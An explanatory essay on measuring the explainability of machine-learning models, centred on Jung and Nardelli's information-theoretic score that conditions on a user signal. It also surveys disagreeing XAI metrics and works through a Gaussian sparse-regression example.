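# Measuring how explainable a machine-learning model is to a particular user

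## The measuring problem and the information theory it needs

Explainability, which many researchers also call interpretability, is the degree to which a person can understand why a machine-learning model gives its outputs, or can predict them. It matters most when the outputs inform decisions about people. *Explainable Empirical Risk Minimization* (Zhang, Karakasidis and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of European policy-makers who relied on machine-learned predictions when they closed schools during the Covid-19 pandemic, and then had to explain the decision to the public. Yet there is no widely accepted definition of how explainable a given model is, or standard way to quantify it.

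Explainability is hard to measure partly because it depends on the user, even for a model as simple as a linear regression. A linear regression multiplies each of a few known quantities by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Suppose one estimates the price of a flat from its floor area, its age and its distance from the city centre. A statistician can tell from the three weights how another ten square metres would change the estimate, and roughly what the estimate would be for any flat in town, while someone who never learned algebra would learn very little from them. In *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Personalized Explainable Machine Learning*, Jung and Nardelli (2020) similarly say that a linear regression with few features may be easy to interpret for people with university training in machine learning, but a black box for people with no training in linear algebra.

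A score based only on the regression, such as its number of weights, is the same for both readers and wrong for at least one of them. The model still matters, because even a linear regression becomes hard to grasp once it has a huge number of weights, but a usable score has to depend on the person too. This is a small complication when users resemble each other, as the graduate students on one university programme roughly do. It is a larger one in Jung and Nardelli's example of a video streaming service, whose subscribers range from people with graduate degrees in the subject to people with no formal mathematics beyond school.

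### Data points, models and users

Most of the vocabulary is standard, and *Components of Machine Learning* (Jung, 2019) introduces it with a snapshot of a mountain and a lake. The snapshot is one data point. Its features, written x, are properties that are easy to compute or measure, such as the red, green and blue intensity of every pixel, which would make x a list with three entries per pixel. Its label, written y, is the quantity someone wants to know, such as the lake's water temperature for a swimming app or the time it takes to reach the peak for a hiking app. Labels tend to be hard to measure (somebody has to go to the lake with a thermometer), so we try to predict them from features.

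A model, written h, is a rule for doing so. It turns the features of a data point into a prediction, ŷ = h(x). For linear regression the rule is

h(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ,

and training consists in choosing the weights w₁ to wₙ. Terminology varies a little at this point. Jung calls the single trained rule a "hypothesis" and keeps the word "model" for the whole collection of rules that a method may choose from, whereas in everyday usage the trained rule is itself the model.

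A loss function assigns a number to the error in a prediction. Under squared-error loss, predicting 18 degrees for a lake at 15 degrees gives a loss of (18 − 15)² = 9. The risk of a model is its expected loss on new data points. Nobody can calculate the risk exactly, because the probability distribution of new data points is unknown. Training therefore minimises the average loss over a set of data points with known labels. Statisticians call this average the empirical risk, and they call the method empirical risk minimisation.

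The user is the particular person, or kind of person, to whom the model should be explainable, such as a dermatologist or a city planner. An explanation, written e, is anything shown to the user, other than the data point itself, that helps them understand or anticipate the prediction. It might be a short list of the features most relevant to the prediction, or a few well-chosen comparison cases.

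The user signal, written u, is a quantity recorded for each data point to represent how the user sees that data point. For a short social-media message, Zhang and colleagues suggest that u could indicate whether the message contains a word that the user considers a strong sign of hate speech. For images, they suggest deriving u from EEG measurements of the user's brain activity while the user looks at the picture. Jung and Nardelli, who call u the "user summary", also allow it to be the output of a simpler model built on the few features that the user expects to matter. In their test case, the task is to predict the brightness of one pixel in an aerial photograph of Helsinki from nearby pixels, and u is the average brightness of those neighbours, a summary that someone with experience of image processing might find reasonable.

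Every data point has its own u, y and ŷ, so they are easy to mix up. In the hate-speech case, the label y is whether the message is hate speech, and ŷ is the model's prediction, which may be wrong. The third quantity, u, describes the message from the viewpoint of one reader, who may be a poor judge of hate speech and may know nothing about the model.

Nobody knows beforehand which data point will come next, and Jung and his co-authors treat each one as an independent draw from a fixed probability distribution. The features are therefore random, and so is the prediction, even though a trained linear regression always gives the same prediction for the same features. The user's view of a data point, u, narrows down what the prediction could be, sometimes a lot and sometimes hardly at all. Information theory, the branch of mathematics that Claude Shannon founded in 1948, has a way to measure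 how much u narrows it down.

### Surprise and entropy

The surprise of an event with probability p is −log p. A certain event (p = 1) has zero surprise, and surprise grows without limit as p approaches zero. With a base-2 logarithm the unit is the bit, so heads on a fair coin has a surprise of −log₂ ½ = 1 bit. The logarithm makes the surprises of independent events add up, so two heads in a row, with probability ¼, have a surprise of 2 bits, one for each toss. Some authors use the natural logarithm, which gives the same quantity in nats (1 bit is about 0.693 nats).

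Entropy is the average surprise, with each outcome weighted by its probability:

H(X) = −Σ p log₂ p,

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes of X. For a fair coin both outcomes carry 1 bit, so the average is 1 bit. Now take a bent coin that lands heads nine times in ten. Heads brings a surprise of only 0.152 bits and tails a surprise of 3.322 bits, but tails is rare, and the average comes to 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322 = 0.469 bits. By this measure the bent coin is less than half as uncertain as the fair one. A coin with two heads has an entropy of zero. At the other extreme, k equally likely outcomes have an entropy of log₂ k bits, which is the most that k outcomes can have, so a fair die comes to 2.585 bits.

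The formula uses only the probabilities, so the result is the same whether the two faces are labelled "heads" and "tails" or "approve the loan" and "refuse the loan".

For a quantity that varies continuously, such as temperature, entropy is calculated with an integral over a probability density instead of a sum. The result, called differential entropy, can be negative and depends on the unit of measurement. The same set of temperatures has about 0.85 bits more entropy in Fahrenheit than in Celsius. The difference between two differential entropies does not depend on the unit, as long as both use the same one.

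### What knowing one thing does to uncertainty about another

Put the fair coin and the bent coin in a bag, draw one at random and toss it. Write T for the result of the toss and B for which coin came out of the bag. Heads has probability 0.7, halfway between 0.5 and 0.9, so for someone who did not see the coin the toss has an entropy H(T) of 0.881 bits. Someone who did see it faces 1 bit of uncertainty if the coin was the fair one and 0.469 bits if it was the bent one. Each case occurs half the time, and the average is 0.734 bits. That average is the conditional entropy of T given B:

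H(T|B) = Σ p(b) H(T|B = b),

where b runs over the possible values of B.

A particular piece of knowledge can leave a person less sure than before. An observer who sees the fair coin come out of the bag is left with 1 bit of uncertainty, more than the 0.881 bits they would have had with their eyes shut. But H(T|B) is an average over everything they might have learned, and it never exceeds H(T). The two are equal only when T and B are independent, and H(T|B) is zero only when B determines T, as it would if one coin in the bag had two heads and the other had two tails.

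The gap between the two entropies is the mutual information,

I(T;B) = H(T) − H(T|B) = 0.881 − 0.734 = 0.147 bits.

Seeing the coin gives a person, on average, 0.147 bits of information about how the toss will land. The quantity is symmetric, so a person who sees only the toss gains the same amount of information, on average, about which coin it was.

Conditional mutual information brings in a third quantity. Suppose a friend watches the toss and reports the result truthfully, and call the report R. For someone who has no idea which coin came out of the bag, the report removes all 0.881 bits of uncertainty. For someone who saw the coin, only 0.734 bits were left to remove, and the report is worth that much:

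I(T;R|B) = H(T|B) − H(T|B,R) = 0.734 − 0 = 0.734 bits.

The friend said the same thing to both people, but the one who knew more beforehand got less out of it.

Background knowledge can make a piece of information redundant, but it can also be what makes the information usable at all. When two fair coins are tossed separately, learning how the second landed tells a person nothing about the first, and the mutual information is zero. But if that person already knows whether the two coins match, learning how the second landed also tells them how the first landed, which is a full bit of information.

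For a model, the prediction ŷ replaces the toss, the user signal u replaces the coin from the bag, and the explanation e replaces the friend's report. The conditional entropy H(ŷ|u) is then the average uncertainty that remains about the prediction once u is known. Zhang and colleagues subtract it from a constant to score how explainable a model is to a user. The conditional mutual information I(e;ŷ|u) is the number of bits by which an explanation lowers that uncertainty, and Jung and Nardelli use it to rate explanations. Both quantities depend on u, so the same regression with the same weights can have different scores for the statistician and the person without algebra, because their user signals differ.

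### Where the proposal came from

Alexander Jung, of Aalto University in Finland, and Pedro Nardelli, of Lappeenranta-Lahti University of Technology, proposed the idea in March 2020, and *IEEE Signal Processing Letters* published their paper the same year. Chen, Song, Wainwright and Jordan had already applied information theory to explanations in 2018, using the mutual information between explanation and prediction to learn which explanation to give. That quantity has no term for the user. Jung and Nardelli added one by conditioning on u, and described explaining as a way to reduce the "surprise" of a prediction for a particular user. To the best of their knowledge, theirs was the first information-theoretic approach to personalised explanations.

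In September 2020, Jung posted the first version of the preprint *Explainable Empirical Risk Minimization* as its sole author. His 2020 paper with Nardelli had looked for good explanations of an already trained model to give the user. In the preprint, he used the conditional entropy of a model's predictions to measure its lack of explainability, and proposed training models to keep that entropy low. A later version lists Linli Zhang and Georgios Karakasidis as equal first contributors, and names Arina Odnoblyudova, Jung and Leyla Dogruel, who works in the communication department at the University of Mainz, as the other authors.

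*Explainable empirical risk minimization* (Zhang, Karakasidis and colleagues, 2024) equates explainability with predictability, so that a model is explainable to a user to the extent that the user can anticipate its predictions. The peer-reviewed version came out in *Neural Computing and Applications* in March 2024, with Yu Tian as a sixth author.

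## Why there is no agreed measure of explainability

The score that Jung and his co-authors proposed is one of several hundred ways to measure explainability. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) set out to collect all the metrics that a computer can calculate without test subjects. They searched three databases in January 2025 and found 673 articles, but included only six of them. Authors usually introduce a metric in passing, in a paper about a new explanation method, so the team found most of the original papers by following references from surveys. The final collection covers 362 papers and more than 400 metrics.

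One review merged metrics that work in similar ways into 41 groups and classified them by three criteria. The first is the quality that the metric should capture: brevity, agreement with human expectations, availability for every input, faithfulness to the model's reasoning, similar explanations for similar inputs, the same explanation on repeated runs, or low computing requirements. The second is the form of the explanation, such as a score for each input feature, a comparable example or a written justification. The third is how much the metric interferes with the model. Some metrics use only the explanation, others alter the input or retrain the model, and a few need a specially built dataset. Eighteen of the 41 groups directly measure faithfulness to the model's reasoning, but none of them is generally accepted. Few metrics of any kind have a threshold that separates a good explanation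 from a bad one.

Dembinsky and colleagues rejected four more metrics as flawed or irrelevant. One scores a heatmap of important pixels by its correlation with the image itself, so a copy of the image would score very well. Another concerns counterfactuals, which are altered inputs that change the prediction. It is called "mutual information" but is unrelated to the mutual information between an explanation and a prediction. It gives higher scores to counterfactuals whose altered features are statistically independent of each other, even where the features naturally go together, as height and weight do. Dembinsky and colleagues also left out a property from an earlier survey, the relevance of an explanation to a particular user's needs, because they thought it too subjective for a computed proxy. The user signal u is an attempt at such a proxy.

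Gipiškis and Kurasova (2026), in *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (XAI stands for explainable AI), went through eleven surveys from 2021 to 2025 and found the same disorder. Researchers give one name to different calculations and different names to one property, they test explanations with computed proxies much more than with people, and they often publish no code. Gipiškis and Kurasova also list five recurring faults in how researchers present metrics:

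- They do not declare which property the metric targets.
- They report results without the context in which those results hold.
- They seldom check how sensitive the metric is to its settings.
- They rarely acknowledge or interpret disagreements with other metrics.
- They do not consistently say whether an implementation exists.

Gipiškis and Kurasova's remedy is a one-page card to accompany every new metric. Its four parts cover the metric's identity, scope, validation and relation to other metrics, and it includes a field for how someone could get a high score without a better explanation. They filled one out for "deletion AUC", which removes pixels in the order an explanation ranks them, highest first, and records the area under the curve of the model's falling confidence. An explanation method could game this metric by choosing pixels whose removal makes the picture look unnatural, because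 that could lower the model's confidence even if the pixels had not mattered to its prediction. The completed card is ambiguous about which scores are good. A fast fall in confidence produces a small area, but the card describes the gamed result as a "high" score, and the template has no field for which direction is better. Gipiškis and Kurasova acknowledge that their card does not settle which properties explanations should have, or whether "faithfulness" in one paper is the same thing as "fidelity" in another.

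### Several properties under one name

A single metric would need a single property to measure, but Lipton (2016) argued in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that interpretability covers several. A model is simulatable if a person can work through every calculation from the input and parameters to the prediction in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation makes intuitive sense by itself. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure, for instance whether we can prove that it converges to a unique solution. Post-hoc explanations give people useful information about a prediction without showing how the model works, for example by presenting similar cases alongside a diagnosis.

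A model can have one of these properties and lack another. A regression with three weights is easy to simulate, but if its inputs are anonymous codes, nobody can say what the weights mean. A regression with ten thousand weights and plainly labelled inputs is hard to simulate, even though each weight has a stated meaning, and Lipton points out that such a model may be less transparent than a compact neural network. Even a labelled weight can mislead. In his example, the weight linking vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes indicators of old age, infancy or weak immunity. People have none of the kinds of transparency Lipton describes, but they still explain their decisions after the fact.

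The terms are not settled either. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 100 articles on user studies, notes that researchers often treat interpretability, understandability and transparency as synonyms for explainability. But *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues, 2025) associates interpretability with how a model made a decision and explainability with why it made that decision.

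### No answer key

Faithfulness, which many researchers call fidelity, is how accurately an explanation reflects what produced the model's output. Checking it directly would require comparing the explanation with a correct account of the model's reasoning, but anyone who had that account would not need the explanation.

Suppose a model labels a photograph "boat", and a heatmap indicates that it relied on the water. The model may really recognise boats by the water around them, in which case the heatmap has revealed a defect, or it may rely on the hull, in which case the heatmap is wrong. Someone who sees only the photograph and the heatmap cannot tell which is true. A heatmap that highlights the hull would look more convincing, but it could also be wrong.

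The most common way around this problem is to compare explanations with reference answers made by people. Dembinsky and colleagues found 119 papers with a metric of this type. In some, people mark the parts of the input that they consider relevant. This tests whether the explanation matches human expectations, so a faithful explanation will fail if the model relies on other parts. In others, researchers generate artificial data in which only certain features determine the label, such as pictures of flowers that differ only in their petals. This works better if the data allow only one way to get the right label, but sometimes they allow several. Also, an explanation method that does well on artificial flowers may do badly on a model that classifies X-rays.

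### Metrics of one property that disagree

Without an answer key, researchers test faithfulness indirectly, usually by changing the input and watching the output. There are many ways to do this. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, examine three of them. Two apply to explanations that pick out a set of important words, R, from a text x. If s is the probability that the model assigns to its predicted class, then

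sufficiency = s(x) − s(only the words in R),

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without the words in R).

An explanation should score low on sufficiency, which means that the chosen words support the prediction by themselves, and high on comprehensiveness, which means that the prediction weakens without them.

Measures of explanation quality can conflict. Suppose a model gives a film review containing only the words "awful", "terrible" and "slow" a 0.9 probability of being negative, and gives an empty review 0.1. Adding "awful", "terrible" or both raises the probability by 0.7, and adding "slow" raises it by 0.1. One explanation names "awful" as the important word and another names "slow". If a measure keeps only the named word, the first explanation scores better, because the probability is 0.8 with "awful" and 0.2 with "slow". If a measure deletes the named word instead, the second scores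 better, because deleting "slow" lowers the probability to 0.8 while deleting "awful" leaves it at 0.9.

| Explanation | Probability with only this word | Probability without this word | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "awful" | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| "slow" | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

"Awful" is a much better explanation than "slow" by sufficiency, which measures whether a word is enough on its own to produce the model's prediction. "Slow" is better by comprehensiveness, which measures how much the prediction depends on a word, because removing "awful" has little effect as long as "terrible" is there. Both results are correct because the two metrics measure different things.

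The remaining criterion, infidelity, applies to explanations that give every feature a numerical score. It measures how well those scores predict what happens when the input changes. If φ is the list of scores and I is a random change to the input, infidelity is the average of

(φ·I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])²,

the squared gap between the predicted and the actual change in output. Shanklin and colleagues show that any two of these three criteria can rank a pair of explanations in opposite orders.

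*DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky et al., 2026) applied 13 explanation methods to four models that process the text, layout and image of documents, and scored the results with 17 metrics across three tasks and eight datasets. Several of the faithfulness metrics agreed moderately to strongly with each other, but the researchers judged the results from two metrics, infidelity and monotonicity, unreliable. The most faithful method overall was occlusion, which hides one part of the document at a time and records how the output changes. This is slightly weaker evidence for occlusion than it appears, because many faithfulness metrics also remove features and record how the output changes.

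*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) compares a newly proposed metric with established ones. Each metric ranked the same four explanation methods in 1,040 combinations of dataset, model and data split. The new metric's average rank correlation was 0.452 with faithfulness correlation, its closest relative, and 0.433 with infidelity, where 1 means identical orders and 0 means unrelated ones. With four methods, the correlation is 0.4 if one metric's first choice comes third on the other and the rest keep their order. Infidelity agreed with the new metric about as closely as faithfulness correlation did, although Saifullah and colleagues had found infidelity unreliable on documents.

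Agreement can be worse when the explanations are in words. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) used two yes-or-no metrics to assess the faithfulness of explanations that language models had written for a set of common-sense questions. The results differed in 48% of cases on average across four models (range 36% to 54%), close to the 50% expected from two coin tosses. The same metric was more lenient in about two thirds of the disagreements and stricter in the rest, so the metrics differ in more than strictness.

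Shanklin and colleagues think better measurement will not make the metrics agree. They rewrote eight faithfulness criteria in a common form that specifies which altered inputs to test, what counts as a good response from the model, and how to combine the results. The criteria rest on different assumptions about what an explanation claims, so they conclude that "be accurate about the model" is an incomplete instruction, which people have to complete according to what they need the explanation for. The common form makes this conclusion easier to reach, because it covers only tests that compare the model's scores on original and altered inputs. It excludes tests that retrain the model, where the disagreement might be more fundamental.

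### Different users, different purposes

People need explanations for very different purposes. Paterakis and colleagues describe engineers who hand over a model with a ranked list of influential variables and believe they have explained it. The decision-makers who will use the model want to know why one variable matters more than another, and how the prediction would change if they intervened. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, add that the time available to understand an explanation also varies. A clinician at the bedside needs to understand it within moments, whereas a scientist studying a large biological dataset may have days.

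Even one document can have several purposes. In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must send the applicant a notice with the "principal reasons". As Shanklin and colleagues recount, lawmakers wanted these notices to discourage discrimination, since lenders who must explain themselves are less likely to discriminate, and to help applicants see where they fell short. The reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender scored, but the official guidance does not prescribe a method for selecting them. A lender may, for example, name the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of those who only just passed, or furthest below the average of all applicants. Someone with large debts and a short credit history could receive a different main reason under each method, and both notices would follow the guidance.

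Other legal texts and standards also leave the measure open. Article 13 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations that deploy them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Article 86 gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in certain decisions that significantly affect them. According to *The National Law Review* (July 2026), an amendment has postponed the Act's high-risk duties, including Article 13, to December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology published four principles in 2021: a system should give reasons, its users should be able to understand them, the reasons should correctly reflect how the system reached its output, and the system should operate only within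 the limits of its knowledge. Neither the two articles nor the four principles contain a numerical test. ISO/IEC TS 6254, an international technical specification from 2025, describes methods for meeting the objectives of different stakeholders but sets no pass mark.

### The cost of asking people

The obvious way to find out whether an explanation helps someone is to test it with that person. Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish three levels of evaluation by how close they come to such a test. In application-grounded evaluation, real users do the real task, such as doctors making diagnoses with the help of the explanations. In human-grounded evaluation, people, often laypeople, do a simpler task, such as choosing the better of two explanations or predicting the model's output from an input and an explanation. Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people and uses a formal proxy for quality,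 such as the number of features a model uses.

Experts' time is expensive, and even a simple study with lay participants needs money and usually ethical approval, whereas a computer can count features in a moment. This helps explain why the eleven surveys show a heavy tilt towards computed proxies. But proxies still need experiments to justify them. Doshi-Velez and Kim considered proxies most appropriate for kinds of model that tests on people had already validated, and Gipiškis and Kurasova report that researchers rarely validate a metric beyond the setting in which they developed it. The entropy score is also a computed proxy, although its user signal can come from a real person.

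### Four things to measure

Most proposals for what to measure come down to faithfulness, simplicity, simulatability or benefit to decisions.

Dembinsky and colleagues treat faithfulness as the most important property of an explanation. If an explanation does not have to be true of the model, anything could count as one, and a clear and convincing falsehood is worse than no explanation because people will act on it. A doctor who wants to know whether a diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence needs a faithful answer more than a short one. But an explanation can be faithful even if nobody understands it. A complete printout of a neural network's weights would be perfectly faithful but useless to most people.

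Measuring simplicity addresses that problem. People can only take in so much at once, and it is easy to count the rules in a list, the leaves of a decision tree or the features in an explanation. Dembinsky and colleagues found 51 papers with metrics of this kind, and they recommend brevity as often the most practical consideration for making explanations accessible. But the count is the same for every reader, which was the objection to scoring a regression by its number of weights. It also gives no way to compare models built from different components. Doshi-Velez and Kim ask how one would rank a model that uses few features against one that uses few prototypes, which are typical examples that the model compares with each new case.

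Simulatability here means how well a person can work out what a model will output for a given input. Anyone can check such predictions by running the model, whereas there may be no correct answer against which to check an explanation. The result also depends on the person who takes the test, as a measure of explainability should. Lipton treats simulatability as the strictest sense of transparency, Doshi-Velez and Kim include it among their tests on people, and Jung and his co-authors build on a related idea when they equate explainability with predictability. Its weakness is that a person might predict the output correctly without knowing the reason for it.

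The argument for measuring benefit to decisions is that explanations exist to help people do something, so we should check whether they do it better. Doshi-Velez and Kim regard success on the real task as strong evidence, and suggest comparing it with how much explanations written by people help. However, such a result applies to one task and one group of users, and it reflects the quality of the model as well as that of the explanation. Dembinsky and colleagues rejected, on similar grounds, a metric that scored explanations of text classifiers by how useful the highlighted words were for sorting documents. They objected that it measures usefulness for another task rather than the quality of the explanation, but someone who cares about decisions would judge quality by usefulness.

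### Whether to look for a single metric

These disagreements have led some researchers to conclude that nobody should be looking for a single metric. The strongest form of their argument is that if explainability is several properties, and even faithfulness has no definite meaning until someone specifies a use, then more research will not find the correct metric because there is no single quantity to measure. Combining several metrics into a weighted total does not solve this, since whoever sets the weights decides how much each property matters, and the total obscures that decision.

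A single official metric would also be easy to exploit. For example, an explanation that names the same concept for every input is brief and perfectly stable, but useless. Some methods for generating counterfactuals already optimise the qualities researchers later use to evaluate them, and a measure tends to become less useful when people optimise for it. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) therefore recommends that researchers use several different metrics, treat none as authoritative and report where they disagree.

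The argument for a shared measure is that without one, nobody can tell whether the field is making progress. Doshi-Velez and Kim complained that researchers relied on knowing a good explanation when they saw one, which cannot establish whether one model is more interpretable than another. An author with 41 kinds of metric to choose from can also pick the one on which their method performs best, and reporting several metrics only helps if someone else chooses them. Doshi-Velez and Kim point to fairness and privacy as areas where formal definitions allowed rigorous research to flourish.

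Fairness has several competing formal definitions, and people still argue over which is right. Fairness research could flourish because each definition was exact, so two teams using the same one could compare their results. The example of fairness therefore supports exact, shared measures of particular properties, with the user and the purpose stated, but not one overall measure of explainability. Researchers can propose such measures without first settling what "explainability" means, as long as they say which property each one captures and give some evidence that it does.

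## Explanation as communication: how many bits an explanation adds

Jung and Nardelli proposed measuring one property of an explanation, which is how much it lowers a particular user's uncertainty about a prediction. In their setting, a sender who knows the prediction ŷ sends the explanation e as a message to a receiver, whose existing view of the data point is recorded as the user signal u. Psychologists and philosophers of language had described everyday explanation in similar terms decades earlier. They didn't measure it in bits, but their account includes several things that the mathematics leaves out.

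### How people explain things to each other

Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, drew on more than 250 social science publications because he thought AI researchers relied on their own intuitions about what makes an explanation good. One of his main findings is that explanations are social, in that people fit them to what they think the listener believes.

Much of this part of the review rests on the psychologist Denis Hilton, who pointed out that the verb "explain" needs three things: someone explains something to someone. In Hilton's conversational model, as Miller recounts it, a person first works out why an event happened and then presents the cause to a listener. The purpose of the second step is to close a gap in the listener's knowledge. Hilton argued that it follows the rules the philosopher Paul Grice had set out for cooperative conversation, known as Grice's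 maxims:

- Quality: say only what you believe and have evidence for.
- Quantity: say as much as the listener needs, and no more.
- Relation: be relevant.
- Manner: be clear, brief and orderly.

An explainer should therefore leave out causes the listener already knows. The explosion of the space shuttle Challenger certainly required oxygen in the atmosphere, whereas the faulty seal is only a likely cause. The seal is still the better explanation, because everybody takes the oxygen for granted.

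Slugoski and colleagues tested this with a police report about George, a young man charged with assault after a school fight. Participants read about both George and the circumstances of the fight, then explained the assault to someone they believed already knew about George, about the circumstances, or about neither. They tended to pick a cause that they thought the listener had not heard of.

Saying too much can also do harm. Tetlock and Boettger asked people to predict the grades of a student who studied either 3 or 31 hours a week. When the description also contained irrelevant details, the predictions became less extreme in both cases. The effect disappeared in a later experiment when people learned that the details had been picked at random. Apparently people had assumed that the details were mentioned for a reason. In *Explainable AI* (2017), Miller and colleagues recommend Grice's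 maxims as criteria for explanations in pictures as well as speech.

### What the mathematics keeps

Jung and Nardelli's score, the conditional mutual information

I(e;ŷ|u) = H(ŷ|u) − H(ŷ|u,e),

captures Hilton's central point. An explanation that repeats what the user already knows scores zero, however important the fact may be to the model, and two users with different signals can need different explanations of the same prediction.

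Mutual information captures the other maxims less well. It does not change when someone rewrites the message in another language or a secret code, as long as the original can be recovered, so it does not reflect clarity. An irrelevant detail cannot lower the score either, although it clearly affected the people who were guessing grades. The formula also does not include the user's question. Miller stresses that people usually ask why one thing happened instead of another, so an applicant who asks why she got a smaller loan than her neighbour needs a different answer from one who asks why she got a loan at all.

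The formula also makes no distinction between causes and other statistical relationships, whereas people want causes. Miller imagines a student who asks why he got only 50% on an exam. Hearing that most of the class scored around 50% would not satisfy him. Yet if he had not seen his mark, he would have learned a good deal about it from that fact, so I(e;ŷ|u) would be high.

In an example from Antaki and Leudar, "The water is hot because the central heating is on" is an explanation if the listener already knows that the water is hot, but an argument that it must be hot if the listener doubts it. Jung and Nardelli's formula measures the second case, because it counts what the user learns about what the prediction is. If the user has already seen the prediction, no uncertainty remains and every explanation scores zero. But people often ask for an explanation because they have seen the prediction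 and want to know the reason for it.

The score therefore has to refer to a user who has not yet seen the prediction. It is a fairly reasonable stand-in for understanding, since someone who could have foreseen a refusal from the explanation has probably grasped something about how the model works. Miller cites the philosopher Michael Scriven, who argued that we should test understanding with new questions instead of asking people to repeat what they heard. By that standard the formula is a rather weak test, because it covers only the data point being explained.

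A formal model by Halpern and Pearl addresses the question "why" more directly. It represents the listener's knowledge as the set of situations they consider possible, and an explanation supplies facts that eliminate some of these until the cause is clear. This requires a causal model of the event. Jung and Nardelli's quantity requires only the joint distribution of u, e and ŷ, so it is far easier to calculate but cannot distinguish a cause from a correlate.

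### Choosing features for nobody in particular

Two years earlier, in *Learning to Explain*, Chen, Song and colleagues (2018) chose explanations by the unconditional mutual information I(e;ŷ). Their explanation is a small set of k features from the data point, such as ten words from a film review, and the set can differ between data points. They prove that the best set for a data point leaves the least average surprise about the model's output, or equivalently, allows the shortest coded message for that output.

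Nobody can calculate this mutual information exactly for a large model, so Chen and colleagues' method, L2X, trains two neural networks together. The first, the selector, scores each feature and keeps the k with the highest scores. The second receives only those features, with zeros in place of the rest, and is trained to reproduce the model's output. The better it does, the higher the lower bound on the mutual information, and the selector learns to pick features that raise this bound.

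Chen and colleagues tried L2X on a model that classified film reviews as positive or negative with 90% accuracy. The reviews averaged 231 words, and L2X selected ten words from each. Given only those ten, the model repeated its prediction for over 90% of the reviews. The researchers also showed the ten words to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and asked them to infer the sentiment of 500 reviews. The workers' answers agreed with the model's 84.4% of the time, slightly above the 83.3% accuracy that Chen and colleagues quote from earlier work for people reading whole reviews. Agreement was 77.4% with a different model and one selected sentence instead of ten words.

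Film reviews suit a method that ignores the user, because nearly everyone who reads English knows that "boring" is bad, so the workers had much the same relevant background. Users' backgrounds differ more in other tasks, such as when a dermatologist and a patient look at a photograph of the same mole.

### The Gaussian case

Jung and Nardelli show what conditioning on u does by working through a case that has an exact solution. Suppose that the features follow a joint Gaussian distribution (the multivariate bell curve) with mean zero, and that both the prediction and the user signal are weighted sums of the features:

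ŷ = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ and u = v₁x₁ + … + vₙxₙ.

The explanation consists of the values of at most s features. The task is to choose which ones.

The entropy of a Gaussian quantity with variance σ² is ½ log₂ σ² plus a constant. The constant cancels when we subtract one entropy from another, which leaves

I(e;ŷ|u) = ½ log₂ [Var(ŷ|u) / Var(ŷ|u,e)].

The numerator is the variance of the prediction for someone who knows only u, so it is the same whichever features we show. Maximising the information therefore means minimising the denominator, the variance that remains after the explanation. For Gaussian quantities, this remaining variance equals the smallest average squared error that anyone can achieve by estimating ŷ from u and the shown features with a linear formula. The best explanation is thus the solution of

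minimise E[(ŷ − αu − β₁x₁ − … − βₙxₙ)²], with at most s of the β's different from zero,

and the features to show are those with a non-zero β. This is sparse regression, a standard problem in statistics. To solve it in practice, one replaces the expectation with an average over data points for which x, ŷ and u are known. The true label y plays no part, because the explanation concerns what the model predicts, right or wrong.

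Checking every possible set of features soon becomes impractical, since there are about 75 million ways to choose 5 features out of 100. Jung and Nardelli suggest the Lasso, which drops the limit s and adds a penalty of λ(|β₁| + … + |βₙ|) to the squared error. The penalty pushes small β's to exactly zero, and a computer can find the minimum efficiently even with many features. The penalty excludes α because the user already has u. If the features are only weakly correlated with each other and with u, the Lasso can find the same features as the exact method.

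The procedure chooses one set of features for each user and shows the values of those features for every data point, whereas L2X could pick different words from every review. Using the same features throughout loses nothing in the Gaussian case, because the remaining variance does not depend on the features' values. With other distributions, the variance might depend on those values.

### An example with three features

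For example, a model might predict ŷ = 3x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃, where the features are independent Gaussians with variance 1, and we may show the user one feature. For a user who sees none of the features, the variance of the prediction is 3² + 2² + 1² = 14.

For a user who already knows x₁, the remaining variance is 2² + 1² = 5. Showing x₂ reduces it to 1, a gain of ½ log₂ 5 = 1.16 bits. Showing x₃ reduces it only to 4, and showing x₁ leaves it unchanged. For a user who knows x₂, the remaining variance is 3² + 1² = 10. Showing x₁ reduces it to 1, a gain of ½ log₂ 10 = 1.66 bits.

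| What the user knows | Variance left before the explanation | Bits gained from x₁ | Bits gained from x₂ | Bits gained from x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 14 | 0.74 | 0.24 | 0.05 |
| x₁ | 5 | 0 | 1.16 | 0.16 |
| x₂ | 10 | 1.66 | 0 | 0.08 |
| The average of all three | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The criterion without u matches the row for a user who knows nothing, so it selects x₁ for everybody. That choice is best for the user who knows x₂ but useless for the user who knows x₁. In this example, the Lasso with the average squared error and λ = 3 makes the right choice for both users, selecting only x₂ for the user who knows x₁ and only x₁ for the user who knows x₂.

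Prior knowledge can also make an explanation more informative. Showing x₁ reduces the variance from 14 to 5 for the user who knows nothing and from 10 to 1 for the user who knows x₂. Both reductions are 9 units, but the second is proportionally much larger.

The last row is less intuitive. Someone who knows the average of the three features can already estimate the prediction quite well, but does not know whether a high average comes from x₁, which counts heavily, or from x₃, which hardly counts. Learning either feature's value helps to settle this, so the feature with the smallest weight is now as informative as the one with the largest. x₂ has exactly the average weight, so learning its value adds no information.

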